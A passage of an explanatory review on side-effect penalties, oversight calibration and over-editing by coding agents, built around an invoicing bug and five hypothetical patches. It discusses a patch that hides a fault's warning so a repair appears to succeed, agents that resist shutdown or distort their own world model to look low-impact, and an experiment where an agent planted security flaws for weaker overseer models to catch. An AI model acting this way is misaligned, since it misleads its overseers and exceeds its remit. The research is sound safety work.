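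Updates to software libraries often cause faults of this kind. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes behavioral breaking changes, in which a library behaves differently although programs call it the same way. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) describes BBCFixer, a repair tool that runs a failing test with both the old and new versions of the library. It then ranks the calls whose results differ to find the one that caused the failure. The working state BBCFixer uses for comparison therefore includes the program's surroundings. The method needs a failing test, which the clerk's firm may not have.

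**Documentation** can help even when a program has never worked, because it can describe how the program was meant to work. But it tends to leave out whatever seemed obvious to its author, such as the use of negative amounts for refunds. It can also be out of date, or repeat the fault because somebody wrote it by reading the faulty code.

Research on library updates is mixed on how reliable documentation is. *Accepted but Wrong* cites work on a tool called DepRepair, which found that the decisive evidence often lies in a library's release notes or in the differences between its versions. *Who Broke Me?* calls documentation unreliable for behavioral changes. Both can be right, because a release note may be decisive if it exists, but library maintainers can't announce a change they did not notice, as Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems*, a review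 of 97 studies. Even planned changes often come without warning. In one reviewed study, only 5.4 percent of some 22,000 Java packages used the standard tag that marks a function as due for removal.

**Existing tests** are more precise than a manual because each one records the output somebody expected from a given input. But they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and if the faulty program passes them all, none of them checks the last line properly.

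A test can also contain the fault. Programmers sometimes make tests by saving a program's current output and treating any later difference as an error. If someone did this while the loop was wrong, the test's expected total for the 75-euro order is 65 euros, so patch A will fail and patch E will pass. An agent that sees patch A fail has to find out where the expected figure came from before it changes either the patch or the test.

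**The present arrangement of things** can also show what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) argues that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot gets there, so the condition of the place reflects their preferences. If a fragile vase in the middle of a room is intact, whoever lives there has probably been walking around it. The paper's algorithm simulates how a person with different possible preferences would have acted, then favors the preferences that best explain what the robot sees.

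One of Shah and colleagues' experiments is close to maintenance. A toy train stopped unless it got a fresh battery every ten steps. Alice began with two batteries, and the robot found one left and the train running. The robot's instructions rewarded it only for being at a door. Robots penalized for changing things treated using the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. The robot with Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and it put the battery in.

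However, the train was still running, and a repairer lacks that evidence. If the train had stopped long ago with a good battery beside it, the same reasoning would suggest that Alice didn't care about it. Something similar happened in a variant where the robot did not know Alice's starting situation. In some of the simulated pasts, Alice had let the train run down, and the algorithm gave a very small positive value to the train losing charge, although the robot still delivered the battery.

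The passage of time has a similar effect. When Shah and colleagues had the algorithm assume that Alice had been acting for longer than she had, it still inferred well what the robot should avoid but became worse at inferring tasks. If Alice has picked only two apples in 100 steps, she apparently doesn't want apples much. By the same logic, people seem to mind the missing last line of the invoices less the longer it has been missing.

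The algorithm also broke a vase far from any route Alice would have taken, because it could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase being intact. An agent that studied a month of orders with no refunds could make the same mistake with patch B.

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from small grid worlds to simulated robots, which learned a particular skill from a single state. But that state came from a robot already performing the skill as well as possible. A broken program gives no such example of the function that has failed.

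The parts that still work can be a better guide to what a repair should restore. The warning about wrong totals is strong evidence that invoices should match their orders, even if no invoice ever has. Patch E would hide this evidence from the next agent.

If these sources disagree, the agent should check where each came from before counting how many support each answer. A manual and a saved test that both come from the faulty program are no better evidence together than the program alone. The warning is better evidence because it is based on the orders, which the fault did not affect.

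### When others depend on the fault

Even when the intended state is clear, restoring it can break something else. Suppose another of the firm's programs reads the invoices and reports sales. Two years ago, a colleague noticed that the totals were too low and, instead of repairing the invoicing program, made the sales report look up the last line of each order and add it. For the order worth 75 euros, the report reads 65 and adds 10 to get the right figure. After patch A, it reads 75, adds 10 and shows 85. A bookkeeper who adds the missing line by hand can stop once it is back, but the program will keep adding it. Nothing crashes, and the firm may pay commission on sales it never made.

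The workaround is therefore good evidence that the line belongs on the invoice, and it is also why patch A alone causes a new error.

Programmers call this problem Hyrum's Law. In their review of breaking changes, Chen and colleagues explain that someone will eventually depend on any observable behavior of a program, including its bugs. They found two studies that counted maintainers' reasons for breaking changes, and bug fixes had the smallest share. That is a little reassuring, but maintainers can't report breaking changes they don't know they made.

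The review also suggests that most changes harm few people. In one study of Java libraries, breaking changes affected only 7.9 percent of the programs that used the libraries. But another study found that widely used functions broke about as often as obscure ones, possibly because maintainers can't easily tell which functions others rely on. An agent that sees only the invoicing code can't easily tell either. The people affected may also struggle to recover. *Who Broke Me?* cites a study in which 18 percent of the bugs that behavioral changes caused in other programs remained unfixed, although most developers had tried to fix them.

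The age of a fault matters too. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) warns that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on it. The paper discusses agents that undo their own past actions, but the same applies to old faults. A loop that broke yesterday probably has no workarounds, but one that broke two years ago may have several, and some may be in customers' software, where the agent can't look for them.

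People who depend on a fault don't always want to keep it. The colleague who wrote the sales report relied on the line being missing only because the report corrects for it, and would presumably be glad to see the line restored. But the clerks who enter refunds as negative amounts want the behavior itself, whether or not the original programmer intended it. Before calling such behavior a fault, the agent should find out whether people are using it or just compensating for it.

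Alongside patch A, it would be safer to make the sales report compare each invoice with its order and add only what is missing than to delete the workaround. The invoices from the past two years still lack their last line, so without the workaround, a new report on last year's sales would be too low. The comparison works for old and new invoices, and it doesn't matter which of the two changes goes live first.

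This requires changing a program that the clerk never mentioned and may well take more lines than patch A. If the agent has no authority to make that change, patch A is still the right correction to the invoicing program, but the clerk needs to know about the double counting before the firm starts using it.

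## Penalties on how much an agent changes

A side-effect penalty needs more than a baseline. The designer must also decide how to score the difference from it, and how heavily that score should count against finishing the task. The scoring formula is an impact measure, and it enters the agent's reward as follows:

total reward = task reward − λ × impact

The designer chooses the weight λ, and Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain what it must achieve. An agent that walks across a room may save a little time by knocking over a vase, and the penalty should outweigh that gain. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. A strict ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette.

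If the shortcut is worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking either the vase or the eggs has an impact of 0.5, any weight between 2 and 100 gives the behavior people want. But nobody knows these numbers in advance, and the workable range may be much narrower.

This approach is attractive because the designer can describe the task without listing everything the agent shouldn't disturb, such as a vase. The penalty is supposed to cover whatever nobody thought to list.

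### Relative reachability

A simple impact measure scores an agent on whether it could still return to the baseline. One irreversible action already gives the maximum score, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking another hundred. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has made harder to reach.

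The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, only the chance of ever getting there counts.

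For a current state *c*, a baseline *b* and a set *S* of possible states, the impact is

impact = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

The formula averages how much harder each state *s* in *S* has become to reach, counting any state that has become easier to reach as zero.

A room with ten vases, each intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states. With γ equal to 1, breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, for an impact of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the impact to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. More damage always scores higher, but breaking all ten vases scores less than twice as high as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently, because people care much more about being able to reach some than others.

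### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the list of states with a list of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action for changing how well the agent could pursue those goals. In its simplest form, with *n* goals, the impact of taking action *a* in state *s* is

impact = (1/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

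Qᵢ(s, a) is the value the agent could attain for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The second term is the value it could attain for that goal if it did nothing at this step and then pursued the goal in the same way. The original version divides by the total value attainable after doing nothing, instead of by *n*, so that the designer's choice of units for the goals doesn't matter.

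If the ten goals are to keep each of ten vases intact, every broken vase adds 0.1 to the impact, so the impact rises in proportion to the damage. Relative reachability is roughly the special case of this measure with one goal for each possible state and no penalty for gains.

Preserving an agent's ability to pursue arbitrary goals, even ones nobody has given it, may preserve its ability to pursue the right one. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to depend on the same things as the ability to achieve others. For example, if a factory robot spills paint, the spill gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including those its designers forgot to specify.

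Turner and colleagues also penalize gains in what an agent can do, because an agent about to be switched off could pursue almost any goal better by preventing the shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would ignore that gain. But penalizing gains can also discourage desirable changes, as Krakovna and colleagues note, and these include repairs.

### The five patches with three other goals

Suppose the firm wants its invoicing program to do three things besides what the clerk asked for: issue a refund, feed the tax export and print in the old format. The tax export reads the invoice lines, so it works poorly while the last line is missing. The invented values below, from 0 to 1, show how well the firm can do each of these things with the program after each patch.

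| | Issue a refund | Feed the tax export | Print in the old format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Patch A or C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patch B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Patch D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Patch E | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Patch A raises only the value for the tax export, by 0.4, so the mean change across the three goals is 0.13. Patch B makes the same improvement but also lowers the value for refunds by 0.8, so its mean change is 0.40. The next table gives this mean absolute change from inaction, a version that counts only losses, and the change from a working program with all three values at 0.9.

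| | Change from inaction | Losses from inaction | Change from the working state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A or C | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Patch D | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Patch E | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |

Patch E has no impact relative to inaction, so the penalty alone favors hiding the fault. As before, a large enough reward for the repair can outweigh this. If the agent gets 1 point for restoring the last line, patch A scores 1 − 0.13λ and patch E scores 0. Patch A scores higher than patch E for any weight λ below 7.5, and patch B never scores higher than patch A.

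This fails if the agent earns its point when the warning about wrong totals disappears. Patch E then earns the full point, and patch A still earns 1 − 0.13λ. Without a penalty the two would tie, but with any positive λ the agent chooses patch E, which hides the fault.

Counting only losses removes the penalty for making the repair, but A, C and E then tie at 0. Measuring from the working state breaks that tie correctly, because patch E leaves the tax export worse than it should be. Counting only losses from the working state gives the same numbers, because none of the patches improves on it. With this baseline, patch E still has less impact than patch B, even though patch B restores the missing line, so the agent still has to rule out failed repairs first.

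All three versions give patches B and D the highest scores, because each patch removes something the firm could do before. Patch size doesn't affect the score, so patch B, which changes four lines, scores the same as patch D, which replaces the whole program. The versions are useful for detecting lost options, but none can distinguish patch C from patch A, because patch C's 40 new lines leave the firm able to do everything on the list as well as before.

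The result also depends heavily on the list:

- If the designer leaves out refunds, patch B scores the same as patch A.
- If the designer adds the goal of noticing a wrong total, and its value falls from 0.9 to 0.1 under patch E, that patch's impact from inaction becomes 0.20. Patch A's is then 0.10, so the penalty no longer favors hiding the fault.
- If the added goal is instead for a colleague to be able to change the program within an hour, and its value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under patch C, that patch scores 0.20 and patch A scores 0.10.

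A designer can therefore make the measure detect patch C's rewritten code or patch E's missing warning, but probably only if they have already thought of that problem.

It also matters whose abilities the values describe. The original formula uses the agent's own abilities, and a coding agent can usually undo its own patch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a limit on the penalty for changes that are easy to reverse. If the agent can move between two states in either direction within *k* steps, the values attainable from them differ by at most 1 − γᵏ of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.996 and *k* = 5, that limit is about 2 percent.

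An agent that scored only its own abilities would find almost no impact in patch B, because version control makes most patches easy to undo. But the clerks can't edit the code, and for them refunds would stop working. The example therefore scores what the firm can do with the program as delivered.

### From gridworlds to larger tests

Researchers first tested these measures in gridworlds, simulated boards on which an agent moves from square to square. In a test that Krakovna and colleagues used, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it cannot be moved again, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent cannot restore the exact starting arrangement after either route, so a measure based only on whether it could return to the baseline gave both the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shortest route. When the penalty used relative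 reachability or attainable utility, the agent took the longer one.

Turner and colleagues ran five such tests. Some of the results were:

| Does the agent behave as people would want? | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Attainable utility, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a crate out of the corner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
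| Leaves its off-switch working | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keeps a rescued vase off the belt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lets a moving pallet pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The comparison tested more than whether a penalty should measure states or goals. Relative reachability failed the vase test because Turner and colleagues paired it with the inaction baseline, and it failed the off-switch test because it counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalized gains.

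More surprisingly, Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate test. This supports their argument that different goals depend on the same things, at least in a world where a crate stuck in a corner interferes with many goals.

The gridworlds had only dozens of states and one possible side effect each. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a billion states would need a billion billion comparisons. Attainable utility needs only an estimate for each chosen goal, but those estimates are also harder to learn in a large world.

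*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a more demanding test and noted that both measures needed more research before use in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns points for tasks such as creating or removing certain cells. A separate score records how much the agent disturbs green patterns that the task reward ignores.

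For their 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned to compress images of the game into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. Nobody told the agent that the green patterns mattered. Compared with an agent trained without a penalty, it did as follows:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells among a few green patterns | 28% | Higher |
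| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty that counted every changed cell. In the three tasks without random changes, it reduced side effects about as well as the penalty on lost options, or better, but the agent earned less reward. In the fourth task, which had random changes, the agent wandered about and usually earned nothing. A penalty on lost options therefore seems most useful where the world changes by itself, because counting differences becomes misleading there.

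The evidence is limited because Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments they trained them in. At high penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what had happened in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues had no settled explanation. This makes it hard to advise designers on which goals to choose.

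Later work tried to extend the protection to new tasks or to explain which options should be protected. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that was meant to work across tasks. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for staying able to do other tasks later. They left open how to choose those tasks but suggested learning them from human feedback.

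*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) gives a clearer reason for preserving options. It treats a penalty on side effects as the right approach when an agent will learn its true objective only after a delay. Until then, the agent should stay able to achieve a wide range of plausible objectives. This fits the clerk's request well, since the agent doesn't yet know what negative amounts are for. The clerk may explain next week, and the program should still be able to issue refunds then.

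Researchers have since studied the question in agents built on language models. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel such agents will use to avoid harming animals when the task never mentions the harm. It tests the agents' existing behavior without adding a penalty to their reward, and it distinguishes the fuel they use from what they say about animals.

### Criticisms and replies

**Impact can be good or bad.** Lindner and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for every kilogram of waste. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight solves this, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant down and a lower one still leads it to choose the toxic reaction. The penalty could also discourage an unexpected benefit, such as a free way to capture carbon dioxide.

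Attainable utility partly answers this, because the auxiliary goals can include breathing clean air. But Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer then has to specify what is valuable, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Random goals can replace this specification only if the damage affects many goals at once, as a crate stuck in a corner does. A program that rejects negative amounts may affect only people who need refunds, so a penalty based on random goals could easily miss the damage from patch B.

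**Harmless actions can have large effects.** In some environments, even a small movement leads to a very different future. Every action then has a large measured impact, so the agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is set so low that it also allows real damage. Lindner and colleagues, crediting Armstrong and Levinstein with the idea, suggest comparing the probabilities of different outcomes instead of two exact futures. In 2021, they knew of no working version.

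**A repair can look harmful halfway through.** The stepwise baseline's predictions assume that the agent takes one action and then stops. Lindner and colleagues compare this to judging a jump without allowing for a landing. An agent that made patch C in several edits might delete the old function first. If it stopped there, the firm could not issue invoices, so that edit would get a large penalty even though the finished patch would have almost no effect on behavior. Scoring complete patches avoids this problem, as long as the agent tests them before the firm starts using them.

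**The agent has to predict the impact.** Naiff and Goel stress that an agent calculates impact from its own model of the world, which is always incomplete. The agent that wrote patch B presumably didn't know that the firm enters refunds as negative amounts. It would have estimated the value for refunds at 0.9 both before and after the patch, and so found nothing wrong. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could have an incentive to distort its model so that its plans appear to have little impact. They found little research on either problem.

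**The measures are based on the agent's own abilities.** An agent penalized for gaining ability could build a second agent to do what it may not do itself. Naiff and Goel, who take this objection from Stuart Armstrong, explain that the loophole doesn't work against a penalty for losing ability. But a powerful agent may be able to change a great deal and still pursue every goal on the list, so a penalty only for losses could miss large changes.

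One reply is to measure the world directly. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein to compare billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, with what they would otherwise have been. This comparison counts changes regardless of which agent caused them. For the invoicing program, a similar check on a small scale is to compare its output with the saved output of a reference version.

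**The right penalty weight may be hard to find.** Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does its job. This works if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps goes straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. Naiff and Goel add that a designer may not recognize the safe range, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't.

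Some theory supports looking for a middle setting. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe, unless an astronomical amount of information went into specifying that reward. But if a penalty keeps the agent close enough to the behavior that would be best without any information about the goal, the imperfect reward can still improve the outcome. A firm can't work out from this result alone how large the penalty on its coding agent should be.

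### Calibrating the weight during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight change as the agent works. The designer chooses an acceptable rate of bad outcomes, and the system adjusts the weight to meet it. Each decision has four steps:

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing.
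2. Several overseers, which can be weaker language models, score every proposal. The penalty for a proposal is the sum of the absolute differences between its scores and the baseline's.
3. The system chooses the proposal with the highest usefulness after subtracting the penalty times the current weight.
4. It observes whether the result was bad and updates the weight.

The update rule is

new weight = old weight + η × (loss − target)

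where the loss is between 0 and 1, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With a target of 5 percent and η at 0.1, a bad outcome raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One bad outcome therefore cancels out 19 harmless ones.

The guarantee follows from adding up these updates. The total change in the weight is η times the difference between the losses that occurred and the losses that the target allowed. The weight can't rise indefinitely, because above some level the agent always chooses the baseline, which by assumption causes no loss. After *t* decisions, the average loss is therefore at most

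target + ((safe weight − starting weight)/η + 1)/t

The safe weight is the level at which the agent always falls back on the baseline. If the safe weight is 2, the weight starts at 0, and η and the target are as before, the limit is 26 percent after 100 decisions and about 7 percent after 1,000. The limit holds whatever situations the agent meets, but it may take many decisions to become low enough to be useful.

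The proof requires the baseline to be safe and the overseers to score every other proposal at least slightly differently from the baseline. The system also has to observe the losses. A delay of up to *D* decisions in observing a loss adds only *D*/t to the limit.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short, a medium and a long attempt at each repair. For about half of the issues, they had the agent plant a security flaw in the long attempt. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and each copy saw only four random files from the project. The short attempt was the baseline, and choosing a patch with a planted flaw counted as a loss.

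| How the system chose | Patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the short attempt | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the long attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to most of its targets, even though the overseers were weaker than the agent and saw little of the code. That is a considerable improvement on a fixed weight that somebody has to guess. But safety sharply limited how many issues the system solved. At the 5 percent target, it solved only 2.3 percentage points more of them than it would have by always taking the short attempt.

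The short attempts failed to solve 88 percent of the issues, but the method counted none of those failures as losses, so it treated under-repair as safe. A firm could count an unrepaired fault as a loss, but then the guarantee would not apply, because a baseline that often leaves the fault in place would have losses.

In a simpler version of the experiment, Overman and Bayati gave five overseers fixed roles. One looked for changes to unrelated files and functions, and another questioned whether the fix required each change. These two roles come close to checking for overreach. With a target of 5 percent, 6.3 percent of the chosen patches contained a planted flaw, and the system fell back on the baseline for about two-thirds of the issues. But the loss still covered only planted flaws, so the experiment doesn't show how well the overseers recognize a harmless but unnecessary change.

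The method also worked in text-based adventure games where some choices are unethical. In one game, a target of 10 percent gave a violation rate of 8.2 percent, compared with 30 percent without a penalty, and the agent kept 76 percent of its reward.

Overman and Bayati built a gridworld to compare their method with a fixed weight. The agent could harm animals, which were common in summer and rare in winter. When both methods had a violation rate of about 22 to 23 percent, the agent using their calibrated method earned a reward of 70 and the agent with the fixed weight earned 62. The fixed weight made the agent wait in winter, when there was less need for caution.

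However, in a winter run of 70 steps, the calibrated agent did nearly three times as much harm as the other. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because there were fewer animals to harm in each square and moving around brought more reward. The extra harm also follows from the update rule, which lowers the weight after every harmless step. A firm that accepts overreach in 5 percent of patches may therefore get close to 5 percent even in a month when a lower rate would have been easy to achieve.

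Bad outcomes that nobody notices are a more serious problem for repairs. After patch B, a clerk will eventually report that a refund failed, and the weight will rise. After patch E, the warning is gone and the invoices look normal, so the system would probably record a success and lower the weight for the next repair. Making more decisions doesn't correct a persistent error like this.

Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. An agent that deletes all the firm's invoice records once in 1,000 repairs easily meets a 5 percent target, and the weight rises only after the records are gone.

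## Testing whether each part of a fix was needed

An impact measure gives a whole patch one score, so it may not reveal an unnecessary change made alongside a necessary one. A reviewer can look for unnecessary changes by removing one piece of the finished patch at a time and rerunning the program's tests. If they still pass, the repair may not have needed that piece.

### Three notions of a minimal patch

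Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, distinguish three senses in which a patch can be minimal:

- **The global minimum** is the patch with the fewest parts among all patches that the oracle accepts.
- **A 1-minimal patch** has no single part that can go without the oracle rejecting the result.
- **The semantic minimum** is the smallest change in the program's meaning that satisfies a specification.

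Finding the global minimum is usually impractical. A patch of 40 separate lines has about 1.1 trillion subsets, and a search for the smallest one that works could involve testing nearly all of them. Even testing every subset would miss fixes that use lines that aren't in the patch. For example, patch C no longer contains the old loop, so trimming it cannot produce patch A.

A patch is 1-minimal if removing any single part breaks the fix. Checking this takes only one test run per part, or 40 runs for a 40-part patch, but it can miss unnecessary parts that depend on each other. Suppose a patch converts every amount to cents in one place and back to euros in another. Removing either conversion alone makes the totals wrong, so both look necessary, even though the program would work just as well with both removed.

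Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000), in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input*, used this weaker standard for a different job. The developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports and wanted the shortest input that reproduced each failure. Hildebrandt and Zeller's method, delta debugging, shortens such an input automatically:

1. Split the input into two halves and test each. If one half still causes the failure, keep that half and start again.
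2. Otherwise, split the input into smaller pieces. Test each piece alone, then test the input with each piece left out.
3. Whenever a smaller input still causes the failure, continue with that input.
4. Stop when leaving out any single element makes the failure disappear.

The method in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) takes at most *n*² + 3*n* tests for an input of *n* elements, or 1,720 tests for 40 elements. If a single element causes the failure, ten tests are enough for 40 elements. In one Mozilla case, the method reduced 95 user actions to the three that mattered. It can also isolate the difference between an input that fails and one that passes.

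A programmer can shrink a patch the same way, by removing parts as long as the tests still pass, but the result may be hard to read. When Hildebrandt and Zeller reduced a 755-character program that crashed a compiler, the method removed every superfluous space and shortened the function name "mult" to "t". Those changes suit a bug report but not code that a colleague has to maintain.

The semantic minimum is closest to what the clerk probably meant, but finding it requires a specification and a way to search for programs that satisfy that specification. *DirectFix* (Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury, 2015) translated a faulty program and its tests into a logical formula. A solver then looked for a version that passed every test while keeping as much of the original structure as possible. On a 135-line air traffic control program, this took an average of 3 minutes and 20 seconds, compared with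 9 seconds for SemFix, an older tool that was not designed to keep repairs simple. On the bugs that both tools could repair, 31 percent of DirectFix's repairs broke something else, compared with 54 percent of SemFix's.

Goel and colleagues cite DirectFix as an example of the semantic minimum, but it minimizes the change in structure. Mechtaev, Gao and colleagues (2017) list DirectFix among methods that rank patches by syntactic distance, and they cite other work for semantic distance. The difference matters for patch C because its text differs greatly from the faulty program's, but it changes the program's behavior exactly as patch A does.

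Few programs have a full specification, so repair tools usually treat the tests as one. The DirectFix paper gives an example of a wrong patch that passes the tests, with a fault much like the one in the invoicing program. A loop that looks for a character in a string stops one character too early. All three tests search for "?" or "!", so a one-line patch that reports a match for those two characters passes without checking the string's contents. The correct patch also changes one line, replacing `<` with `<=` in the loop.

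### Comparing repairs with a known fix

The minimal fix for a real fault is usually unknown, so Zhu and colleagues created the faults themselves. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems with tests, and inserted one or two small errors into each, such as a wrong comparison or an off-by-one loop bound. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The minimal fix is to undo the inserted errors, which changes at most two lines.

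Zhu and colleagues measure over-editing with this formula:

excess = d(model's version, faulty version) − d(known fix, faulty version)

Here *d* is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. A token is a word, number or symbol in the code. If the known fix replaces two tokens in a 100-token function and the model replaces 22, the excess is 0.22 − 0.02 = 0.20. The averages cover only repairs that pass the tests, because a model that changed nothing would otherwise score well.

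Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. Excluding ties, the majority found the repair with lower excess easier to review in 94.8 percent of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9 percent. The measure therefore agrees closely with reviewers' judgments. It is less reliable as proof of over-editing, because when an annotator separately checked 100 repairs with high excess, 79 had unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and the annotator could not decide about the other four.

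Zhu and colleagues first asked the models simply to fix the function, then repeated the test with an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the share of functions repaired rose from 81.5 to 83.7 percent, and the average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, which left about two-thirds of it. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort improved most, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed because it already edited little.

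The effect may be weaker outside short functions. Goel and colleagues cite a study called RECAP, which found that instructions to keep changes small barely helped agents working on whole projects.

More reasoning and larger models didn't consistently reduce over-editing either. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models behave as if the task were to deliver robust code rather than to restore what the original author intended. They had GPT-5.5 label 530 repairs with especially high excess, and some repairs got more than one label. About 64 percent added broad validation or fallbacks, as patch B does, and about 63 percent solved the task again instead of correcting the existing code, as patch C does. Another 35 percent changed the function's outputs or side effects, though other models agreed only moderately on which repairs belonged in this group.

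According to Zhu and colleagues, the PDB benchmark also inserts known bugs into correct programs, but it scores how precise a model's edits are and how many of the bugs the model repairs. The CanItEdit benchmark uses how much of an edit the tests cover to report superfluous changed lines. Goel and colleagues object to measures based on coverage because a test can run a line of code without requiring it.

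### Training models to edit less

Zhu and colleagues also tried to make restraint a habit by training a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on similar faults. They compared four methods:

| Training method | Repaired, familiar kinds of fault | Repaired, new kinds of fault | Excess on new kinds | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the known minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
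| Copying its own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Learning to prefer small repairs to large ones | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model's general coding score was 32.6 percent before training. Supervised training on known fixes mostly taught the model to reverse those particular errors, so it did very well on familiar faults. On new faults it made very few unneeded edits, but that measure includes only the 45.8 percent of functions it repaired.

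During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each repair 16 times. A working repair received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, and a failed one received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a failure. This scoring may suit faults with a known one-line fix, but a firm sending out wrong invoices would rather have an oversized repair than none. As with the impact penalties, someone has to decide how heavily to penalize size.

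The preference for small edits carried over to real Java bugs. The average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while the share of bugs repaired barely changed, from 7.4 percent before training to 7.0 percent after. Because so few repairs succeeded, this is only modest evidence that the training would help a stronger model.

Zhu and colleagues mention the related training methods PAFT, which trains models to preserve existing code, and PRepair, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward that takes the edits into account. They also trained Qwen3-4B with the preference-learning stage of a third method, AdaPatcher. The trained model repaired 71.8 percent of the new kinds of fault, with an excess of 0.064.

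### Removing parts of real patches

Goel and colleagues needed no known fix, because they tested each part of a patch by removing it. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Replay the agent's recorded edits and split the finished patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Changed lines with only one unchanged line between them belong to the same block, and a new file is one block.
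2. Undo one block and keep the rest of the patch.
3. Rerun the tests for the task. If any of them fails, the block was necessary.
4. Put the block back and repeat with the next one.

The patch's score is the fraction of its blocks that are necessary. In an example from the paper, a function that reads dates raises an error when it gets empty text. An agent's patch contains the fix, a type check, a debugging message and a renamed variable. Of these four blocks, only the fix makes a test fail when undone, so the patch scores 1/4.

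The study covers 7,660 patches that 18 models wrote with GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Of these, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues from real projects, and the rest were for DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages. All the patches solved their tasks, so the study doesn't cover failed repairs or agents that patch code that needs no fix. Goel and colleagues graded the human developers' patches the same way.

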